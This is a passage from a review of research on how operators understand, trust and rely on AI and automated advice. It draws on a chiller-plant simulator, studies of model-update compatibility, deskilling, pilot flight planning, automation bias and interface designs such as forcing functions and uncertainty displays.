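With three people in each group, individual differences could explain much of this. The simulated plant was also simpler than a real one, and its designers knew every equation. A real plant may lack the sensors to compute every term in a balance. *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface* (Reising and Sanderson, 2004) reports that having few sensors may make failures harder to diagnose with such an interface. The evidence supports displaying physical balances beside a learned simulator's recommendation if the measurements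 used to calculate them are independent of those the simulator used.

What a simulator predicts also affects how well people understand it. Reinforcement learning programs often add up a quantity, such as power use, over all future time steps and give later steps less weight, which is known as *discounting*. If each five-minute step counts for 90% as much as the one before, a plant that draws a steady 500 kW has a discounted total of 5,000, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. Luo and colleagues instead chose to predict average power over a fixed period, partly because facility managers found this easier to understand than discounting. No meter in the plant displays the discounted total, but an operator can check a prediction of 500 kW over the next 15 minutes against the meter when the time is up. The team reported the managers' preference but did not test it in an experiment. A fixed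 period also ignores everything that happens after it ends, although operators can easily keep that limitation in mind.

### Updates that raise accuracy and lower team performance

Even a good mental model can go out of date when a team retrains the simulator. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that a program's predictions are reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the program, which was 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and goes on trusting the predictions for those patients.

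The researchers tested the problem with paid online workers, who played a game in which they sorted objects as defective or not defective. An AI assistant suggested a label for each object. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents. Workers could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a simple pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares. The workers could learn this pattern because they saw the result of every choice. The game had 150 rounds, and halfway through, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%.

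For some workers, the updated assistant made mistakes only on objects it had already got wrong, such as small blue squares. For others, it made mistakes on objects it used to get right. The second group earned less than workers whose assistant stayed at 80% accuracy would have, at least until they learned the new pattern.

A worker can lose far more from new mistakes after an update than they can gain from noticing an improvement. Out of 100 objects, a worker who knows the old pattern accepts 80 labels, all correct, and earns $3.20. If the update only removes mistakes, the worker still earns $3.20 without learning anything new, and up to $3.40 after noticing the improvement. But if all 15 of the new assistant's mistakes fall on objects whose labels the worker has learned to trust, the same 80 acceptances include 65 correct labels, which earn $2.60, and 15 wrong ones, which lose $2.40, so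 the worker is left with 20 cents.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what people have learned with a *compatibility score*:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new mistakes. In the worked example it is 65/80, or 0.81.

To use the score for a plant simulator, a team has to decide what counts as right, such as a power prediction within 10 kW of the measurement. Suppose the old version is right in 900 of 1,000 test cases and the new one in 940, including 855 of the original 900. The score is high, at 855/900 = 0.95, but it could not have been lower than 840/900, or 0.93, because the new version makes only 60 mistakes in total. Of those 60, 45 are in cases where the operators had learned to rely on the simulator. For accurate models, the number of new mistakes and the conditions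 in which they occur are therefore more useful than the score. If 40 of the 45 are on cold mornings, for example, the operators can act on that information.

Ordinary retraining can produce much lower compatibility scores. The researchers trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger dataset improved performance every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a much bigger change than adding one more day of plant records, so a simulator retrained every night should have far higher compatibility from one day to the next.

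Small changes can still add up. If each night's retraining broke another 0.1% of the cases that were right at the start, and never repaired any, the score against the original version would fall to 0.91 after 90 days, even though each daily comparison with the previous version would look nearly perfect. A team should compare each new version with both the previous day's version and the one operators were last trained on.

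A team can also train for compatibility. The usual measure of error, L, treats all mistakes alike. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

L_c = L + λD,

where D equals L in cases that the old version got right and zero in the others. With λ = 1, an error in a case that used to be right costs twice as much. In their experiments, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one reduced accuracy noticeably. Training the new version simply to imitate the old one would be a poor substitute, because it would preserve the old mistakes too.

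*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users. The benefit varied widely between users, and some variants of the method made the trade-off worse for some of them. Personalized simulators would also suit a control room badly, because operators hand over to each other at every shift and need to discuss the same simulator.

### Preparing operators for a new version

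Operators need to know how an update will change the program's advice, which a list of software changes rarely shows. A useful release note for the chiller plant might read: "From Monday, the program will often run two condenser pumps instead of one when the load is above 600 tons. Its power predictions are less accurate than before when the outdoor temperature is below 40°F. Until we correct this, check them against the meter." A team can find most of this information by running the old and new versions on past decisions and sorting the differences by weather, load and equipment.

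A team that retrains its simulator every night can't expect operators to read a note about it every morning. The team could keep training nightly but release a new version only once a month, after checking it. The released version can then become out of date as the plant changes. Chillers, for example, lose efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up, and recover it as soon as somebody cleans them. The team could release an extra version after such work, and otherwise send a note only when the replay shows a change that would affect what operators do.

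Rolling out an updated simulator in stages limits how many people have to relearn the system at once. The team might start with one plant, on day shifts, in a season with light loads. For the first week, the screen could show the old recommendation beside the new one whenever they differ noticeably. Operators could then see the changes while the engineers who made them are still available to answer questions.

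Retraining operators can be brief if it concentrates on the new version's mistakes. The trainer picks a dozen situations in which the two versions differ, asks operators what they expect the program to recommend, and then shows them the answer. At least a few should be cases where the old version was reliable and the new one isn't, because experience with the old version won't prepare operators for those. Results from the game suggest that people eventually learn a new pattern, but its players found out after every object whether they had been right. Plant operators get much less feedback, especially about the recommendations they reject.

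### Bainbridge's ironies

Operators who understand a system may still be unable to take over from it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining part harder. The designer automates whatever they can and leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Operators who take over from automation need skills that fade without practice, and they tend to take over when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. They also need to know the current state of the process, which they would already know if they had been controlling it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

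Watching is no easier, because people can't keep up close attention for long when almost nothing happens. If the computer makes better decisions than the operator, or takes into account more than the operator can, the operator has no good way to check each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. The chiller program, which scored 100,000 candidates for each decision, is an extreme case.

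Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant often learned their skills by running it manually, but their successors won't have had that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

In her paper, she argues from practical experience and earlier research on skills. She doesn't measure how quickly particular skills fade, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

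### What studies of skill loss have found

Pilots are a good test because automation flies an airliner for most of a flight. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising an instrument failure. This supports part of Bainbridge's argument, but it suggests that operators' ability to diagnose a problem is a bigger concern for a plant than their ability to work the controls. The study compared pilots at one point in time, so it can't show how much skill each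 had lost.

The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without this software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

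*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss in medicine. It also notes that the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients, the season or some wider trend could account for part of the fall. If doctors chose which patients to examine with the software, those examined without it might have been less likely to have adenomas.

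A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

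| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but the trial's analysis, which allows for differences between doctors, found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The inexperienced group's detection rate of 36.3% in the last phase could largely reflect which doctors did the examinations. The three of the seven doctors with the lowest rates at the start did very few examinations in that phase, and this change in the mix would have produced a rate of about 35.8% even if each doctor had kept their original rate.

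For experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the software was gone, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This interval is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. At the low end, the detection rate would have dropped from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian trial also counted polyps by size, while the Polish study counted confirmed adenomas. The Norwegian trial ran its phases in a fixed order with no comparison group, and inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

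The Polish result is therefore still a reason for concern, but not an established effect. Neither study is a strong test of Bainbridge's argument, because a doctor who uses the software still handles the camera and looks at the whole bowel. Operators of an automatically controlled plant may do nothing for weeks, so their situation is closer to the pilots' and perhaps worse.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. An hour of manual operation a week is only 0.6% of a plant's running time, and operators could use it to practise diagnosis as well as control, for example by working out the cooling load themselves and comparing it with the program's estimate. Practice on the learned simulator would be cheaper and safer, but a simulator fitted to ordinary records is least reliable in the rare conditions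 that operators most need to practise. For those, trainers would do better to use a physics-based simulation or recorded incidents from the plant.

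## Trust, reliance and the two ways they go wrong

Even a well-practised operator with a good mental model has to decide whether to follow each recommendation. Operators can follow bad advice or reject good advice, and trying to prevent one mistake can make the other more common.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the person's behaviour, which trust influences but doesn't determine. An operator who distrusts the chiller program may follow its advice anyway because three alarms are sounding and there is no time to work out an alternative. Another operator may trust the program but reject today's advice because they know a contractor has taken a pump apart. A plant manager therefore can't infer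 how operators use the program from a questionnaire about trust, or whether they trust it from a log of accepted recommendations.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that matches the system's average ability can still be wrong in every particular case. Suppose a program's advice is right 98% of the time on mild days and 70% of the time on freezing nights. An operator who expects it to be right about 90% of the time in any weather trusts it too little on mild days and far too much on freezing nights. Lee and See use the term *resolution* for how closely changes in trust follow changes in the system's ability.

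Trust in a system can rest on three grounds: how it has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. Operators of a learned simulator base their trust mostly on its past performance, because few of them can inspect how it works. Retraining can change how the simulator performs, which would make their experience with it out of date.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance *misuse* and the neglect of useful automation *disuse*. Their third term, *abuse*, is for when designers and managers automate a job without considering how this affects the people who remain. If a manager installs a recommendation program and cuts the shift to one operator, who then has no time to check the advice, the manager is partly responsible for the operator's misuse.

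### Two operators with the same rate of agreement

Reliance is appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Advice is right when following it gives a better result than the person would otherwise have achieved.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance (misuse) |
| **Not followed** | Under-reliance (disuse) | Appropriate rejection |

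Imagine two operators who each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Both follow 80 of them.

| | Right, followed | Wrong, followed | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Operator B | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

A responds appropriately 96 times and B only 68 times. B follows 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, so B tells them apart no better than chance. A manager who looked only at the rate of agreement would see no difference between A and B.

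The table is harder to fill in for a real plant, because nobody measures what the rejected recommendations would have done. The table also classifies advice by its result, so an operator who follows well-supported advice just before an unforecast heatwave will appear to have relied on it too much, but may not have. To find out why people follow bad advice, researchers need to observe how they reach the decision as well as what they decide.

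### Pilots with a flawed route planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) did this in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, with professionals who received advice from a planner with an incomplete model. The planner searched for short routes around bad weather and was not a learned simulator. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so if the forecast showed a gap between two storms, it could route an aircraft through the gap without allowing for the chance that it would close.

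The participants were 30 airline pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about three hours on the study, half of it in training. The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions of the software:

- *Sketching*: the pilot drew a route by clicking on points on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
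- *On request*: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- *Automatic*: the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

All three versions gave access to the same weather data. The pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. Each row of the table gives the number of pilots out of ten for the sketching, on-request and automatic versions, in that order.

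| Case | Quality of the computer's suggestion | Chose it | Worked out routes on both sides of the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable, but close to a storm | 2, 9, 9 | 4, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Good | 6, 9, 10 | 8, 5, 4 |
| 3 | Poor | 1, 3, 4 | 5, 3, 9 |
| 4 | Efficient, but with some risk | 5, 5, 7 | 6, 5, 9 |

For cases 2 and 4, "chose it" means that the pilot went round the storm on the same side as the computer's route.

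In case 1, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of the ten who sketched their own routes stayed further from it than the computer's route did. The think-aloud records suggest that this was because they had to choose each leg in turn. At one point they zoomed in to decide where to go next, saw that the direct leg passed close to the forecast storm, and considered what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on the national map and judged it fine. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and had overlooked the same uncertainty themselves when they designed the case.

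In Case 2 the computer was right, and some pilots who worked without its suggestions chose worse routes. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, where the storm looked smaller. The southern routes had headwinds, used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the wind map.

In case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer automatically suggested the wrong route. It went east, between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged, since summer storms in Texas are volatile. A route further west was better. Pilots who could ask for routes got the eastern one if they allowed no turbulence or rain, and a western one if they allowed a little of each.

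Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's eastern route at the start worked out routes on both sides, more than in either of the other groups. Yet four of them chose the eastern route. Several had worked out a western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They then took the computer's route because they had no other option in mind, and showed no sign of having considered how uncertain the weather around it was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

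These pilots held the alternative to a test that they didn't apply to the recommended route. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of decision support for pilots, says that recommendations push people to reason backward from a proposed decision, which fits what happened here. Most of the pilots did look at alternatives, and made their mistake when they compared the routes. Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because the word suggests that the pilots should have looked at more alternatives.

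Pilots who worked without suggestions also made poor choices. One pilot in the sketching group came up with the eastern route on his own because he compared only the next few points when choosing each leg. Another flew east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

In case 4, the northern route saved about three minutes and 2% of the fuel, but an isolated storm was moving slowly towards it. A third of the pilots preferred the southern route. Neither choice was clearly wrong, so a pilot who agreed with the computer was not necessarily relying on it too much.

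### How much weight the flight-planning results can bear

The evidence from case 1 is fairly strong. If the software version had no effect, a difference in chosen routes this large would arise by chance less than 0.4% of the time. Case 3 matters most in practice, but its evidence is much weaker. Layton and colleagues write that the design could "induce 40% of the pilots studied to select a poor flight plan", but one of the ten pilots who received no suggestion chose the same route. A difference at least as large as four against one would arise by chance about 30% of the time. If the true rates were 40% and 10%, the researchers would have needed about 32 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

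The difference in how many routes the pilots examined in case 3 has stronger statistical support, but it could depend partly on what they had learned from the first two cases, because everyone did the cases in the same order.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, combined data from 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. They concluded that showing people a recommendation early in their own evaluation can affect how they assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives. A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes the dispatchers' experiment as identical to the earlier one with pilots. The 30 pilots appear to be the same people as in the 1994 study, so the new evidence comes from the dispatchers. This evidence matters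 because dispatchers plan routes for a living, while pilots mostly amend them.

Brittle software works well in the situations its designers expected and badly in others. *Weasel*, a paper by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder on software for military planners, reports that a flight planner improved people's average performance at finding fuel-efficient routes but occasionally made some people's decisions worse. It adds that the harm seemed smaller when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's answer, which suggests one possible remedy.

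### Complacency and automation bias

The pilots in case 3 looked at plenty of information, but in other cases people stop looking. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two such problems. *Complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little, so that its failures go unnoticed. *Automation bias* means following automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself.

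Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An operator makes an *omission error* if they fail to notice that the top floor is overheating because the chiller program gave no warning. They make a *commission error* if the program recommends starting a second chiller because a thermometer has drifted, and they start it even though the heat balance on the same screen is visibly wrong.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency mainly when people had several tasks competing for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two problems overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Telling plant operators to be more careful after a missed fault is therefore unlikely to achieve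 much, especially if they are still just as busy.

However, it is hard to say how much monitoring a system needs. If one recommendation in 1,000 is bad and each check takes two minutes, an operator would spend about 33 hours on checks for every bad recommendation found. That is too much if a mistake wastes a few kilowatt-hours, but may be worthwhile if it could damage a compressor. An operator who checks few recommendations is complacent only if more checks would have been worth the time. An experiment therefore can't show whether operators are complacent if it counts the failures they missed but not the time that checks take.

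### More automation helps until it fails

Automation can gather information, analyse it, recommend an action or carry the action out. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that varied how much of this work the automation did, called the *degree of automation*. With more automation, people generally performed better in routine conditions and had less work to do, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed.

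The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. An engineer can use a learned simulator for analysis, by asking what would happen at 46°F, or can receive a recommended setpoint, which is a selected action. The risks can therefore differ even when the simulator and its predictions are the same.

The flight-planning study crosses the same boundary, because the computer worked out the consequences of the pilot's routes in the sketching version and could also choose a route in the others. As in the meta-analysis, the computer's choices helped in a case that suited the planner and probably hurt in one that didn't. Eighteen experiments on varied tasks are few for locating the boundary precisely, and their average is weak evidence about any particular plant. The result is a good reason to test how operators respond to bad recommendations before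 a plant starts using a system that recommends actions, but not a reason to withhold recommendations altogether.

### Why people reject good advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people avoid a forecasting program after they see it make mistakes. In the experiments, participants predicted outcomes such as how well business students would do in their course, using data from the students' applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

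A few days of honest observation can easily mislead an operator in the same way. Suppose a simulator's errors in predicting power have a standard deviation of 10 kW, an experienced operator's have one of 15 kW, both average zero, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The chance that the operator is closer on any given day is

1 − (2/π) arctan(15/10) ≈ 0.37.

If a simulator's typical error is a third smaller than an operator's, the operator's estimates will still be closer on at least three days in about 27% of five-day weeks. An operator who judges the simulator by one such week will conclude that it is worse. Comparing the two over several months would be much fairer.

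Later work suggests that people are not always averse to algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people the same numerical advice but described it as coming either from an algorithm or from other people. Participants without special expertise gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with the aversion Dietvorst and colleagues observed, because they observed it in people who had seen the model make mistakes. People may expect a lot from a program at first and then react strongly when it fails.

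Logg and colleagues also tested professional national security forecasters, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Plant engineers may also discount a simulator's advice, but they sometimes have better reason to, because they know about a dismantled pump or a faulty valve that the simulator has no data on.

False alarms are another reason for disuse, as Parasuraman and Riley emphasise. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, and a warning system flags 95% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. On average, 1,000 recommendations would produce 0.95 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so only one warning in 54 would be correct. At the chiller program's pace, a correct warning would come less than twice a week, and most people would soon stop investigating the warnings. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would make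 about one warning in six correct.

The refinery operators described earlier switch off a predictive controller because they can't follow its moves, so neither fewer false alarms nor more accurate predictions will help them.

### Engineers and designers

Experiments on engineering tasks suggest that the effect of advice depends on who receives it. Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale About the Impact of AI on Human Design Teams*, had teams design trusses, some with help from a deep-learning program. Partway through, the researchers abruptly changed the problem. The program improved initial performance only for the weaker teams, and it made the stronger teams worse throughout. One plausible reading is that a program of middling ability pulls every team towards its own level, which helps only those below it. But the study measured how well the teams performed, not how often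 they were right to follow or reject a suggestion. The program is also several years old, and a better one might help strong teams too.

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human Confidence in Artificial Intelligence and in Themselves*, studied individual decisions to accept or reject AI advice in chess rather than in a design problem. People's confidence in themselves influenced these decisions more than their confidence in the AI. Participants also often blamed themselves for bad results caused by the AI's advice. This could start a vicious circle in which they lost confidence in their own judgement and relied still more on poor advice.

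If the same happens in engineering, a display that reports only the simulator's accuracy is not enough. An engineer deciding whether to follow the simulator's advice weighs it against their own judgement, and may be wrong about how reliable either is. A record of how the engineer's past rejections turned out would help them assess their own judgement, at least in design offices, where a solver can evaluate the rejected designs.

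The most recent evidence concerns software engineers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. In one study it cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts may be especially likely to rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their field, as when a skilled programmer works in an unfamiliar language. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention to them.

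These shortcuts have close counterparts in engineering. Someone who accepts a surrogate's design because the surrogate did well on held-out data is also treating a passed test as proof that the result is correct. A chiller expert may be slightly outside their field when the advice concerns cooling towers. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Supervising a plant also differs from reading code, because an operator can't rerun a period of operation the way a developer can usually rerun a program.

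### How far the experiments resemble expert work

The flight-planning study was unusually realistic in that its participants were experienced professionals and the weather in the crucial case came from real data. It was artificial in that the pilots worked alone and nobody's safety depended on the result. In practice, crews, dispatchers and air traffic controllers plan route changes together, and a colleague might have questioned a path between two storms. The pilots had also used the software for only about an hour and a half.

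Long experience with a program could change the results in either direction. An operator who has seen a simulator's advice every day for a year may have learned when it tends to fail, but may also have stopped checking because the advice has nearly always been good. One in four of the computer's suggestions to the pilots was poor, and experimenters often have to make failures this common to observe any in a short session. Operators at a plant where one recommendation in 1,000 is bad may be much less ready for it, so such experiments could underestimate over-reliance.

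The studies of algorithm aversion differ from engineering in other ways. Many participants had no special knowledge of what they were predicting, and those who saw the model's forecasts learned how each one turned out. A plant operator has useful knowledge that the simulator lacks, but doesn't find out how rejected advice would have turned out. The participants also didn't have to answer to anyone for the result, whereas an engineer may find it easier to defend a failure after following the official recommendation than after overriding it.

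A plant can collect more relevant evidence from its own staff. A trainer could replay 40 past decisions whose results are known, replace ten of the recommendations with plausible bad ones, and ask operators which they would follow. Even this test would exaggerate how often the advice is bad, and operators who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. But it would fill in all four cells of the table for the plant's own operators and simulator, if the trainer can reliably work out what each rejected action would have done.

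## Interface designs that change how people rely on advice

A replay test can compare screens as well as operators, because people may judge the same recommendation differently depending on when they see it and what appears beside it. A useful measure is the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. In the earlier example, the gap was 87.5 percentage points for Operator A and zero for Operator B. A screen that makes people warier of all advice leaves the gap unchanged, because they follow less wrong advice but also reject more right advice. A screen that makes them readier to accept all advice has the opposite effect on each kind of mistake and also leaves the gap unchanged.

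### Asking for the person's own judgement first

People are more likely to agree with advice if they see it before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues list this effect, called anchoring, among the obstacles to supervising AI agents, and recommend adding deliberate friction at important points. Friction of this kind is called a *cognitive forcing function* because it makes people think about the problem instead of accepting an answer straight away.

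Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps with 199 online workers. Workers looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, suggested a swap and gave reasons. Some workers saw the suggestion at once, while others had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

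| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps made people follow wrong advice less often but did not make them more accurate overall, apparently because the steps also led them to reject some good advice. The averages in the table imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. Even with a forcing step, people did worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

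If the same rates held at a plant where one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, then over 1,000 decisions a forcing step would lead operators to make about 50 fewer correct decisions on good recommendations and about 0.2 more on bad ones. Even before counting the operators' time, the step would be worthwhile only if following a bad recommendation did roughly 260 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The exact rates won't carry over from meals to chillers, but the calculation strongly supports reserving forcing steps for a few decisions with serious consequences. Buçinca and colleagues also suggest using them only where they are likely to improve the final decision.

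The three steps did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that asking for a judgement first works best. People found the systems with forcing steps more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). Among the half of participants who most enjoy effortful thinking, the steps lowered both trust and the wish to use the system, yet these participants' final answers improved most when the AI was wrong. Overall, people handled the AI's mistakes best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a plant that chose its screens by a satisfaction survey could easily choose the wrong one.

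A milder forcing step gives only part of an explanation and leaves the person to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance in tests with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts.

None of these experiments used a simulator's advice. The closest evidence comes from the flight-planning study. Sketching their own routes made pilots more careful near one storm, but in another case some pilots chose a slower route because they had not looked at the wind map. Asking people to think first helps only if they have the right information in front of them.

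### Showing uncertainty

An operator who can see when a simulator's output is uncertain can limit their checking to those cases. Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple version of this by showing some participants the AI's confidence as a percentage, beside the usual explanation, when the AI was uncertain. These participants did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only the explanation.

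Pilots benefited more in an older experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had pilots fly a simulator with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Some knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others saw its confidence updated continually. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. A likely reason they benefited more is that they could watch how the aircraft responded and change their minds, whereas choosing an ingredient was a single decision.

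A plant operator is in much the same position as the pilots, because the operator can soon tell from the water temperature whether a setting is working. Of the aids discussed here, the icing aid is also the most like a learned simulator, although it diagnosed a condition rather than searching thousands of predicted futures for the best one. After such a search, an error bar can be far too narrow, and displaying it could encourage people to rely on the simulator when they should not.

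### Giving reasons that people can check

Explanations meant to help people spot bad advice can simply make the advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were. According to Lumbroso's summary, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the performance of person and AI together.

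An explanation can improve the results of a trial even if it only persuades people to follow more advice, right or wrong. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, they will follow eight more right ones and two more wrong ones. The number of appropriate decisions rises by six, although people are no better at telling good advice from bad. The explanation does net harm if following a wrong recommendation is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. A trial should therefore report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

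Lumbroso also describes two later studies of which explanations help. Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to feature attributions, which give the reader nothing to check, and found that explanations showing similar examples improved decisions. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People were better able to tell the two apart when they could look up a source or notice an inconsistency.

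Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an AI's advice by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. In their maze experiments, over-reliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money a correct answer earned. For a chiller plant, this suggests that operators would be better served by "One chiller would let the water reach 46.5°F, and the limit is 45°F" than by a bar chart of Shapley values. The chart is hard to confirm, whereas the operator knows the limit and can watch the thermometer. Nobody in these experiments was supervising a plant or using a simulator, so the advice rests on analogy.

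### Offering several options in place of one

When a program presents one recommendation, the operator only has to accept or reject it. If it presents several, with evidence for and against each, the operator has to compare them and may notice a consideration the program left out. The closest thing to a test of this in a working control room comes from TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany.

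TenneT's operators use a program called GridOptions to prevent power lines from overloading in the next 24 hours. It uses *quality-diversity optimisation*, which searches for good strategies of several kinds instead of only the best-scoring one. This avoids filling the screen with near-identical choices, one of the problems He and Lim expect when people preview several futures. An operator first looks at the overloads expected if nobody intervenes, then compares strategies in a table, opens the predicted loading of individual lines, and checks which switches would have to move.

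In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. In a walkthrough of 11 small tasks, four operators made no mistakes and needed no help, and nobody failed a task. The average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI tools averaged 69. Usability scored 92 and workload 0, the lowest possible, but only three operators gave these ratings, and the researchers had picked two of them for doing well in the walkthrough.

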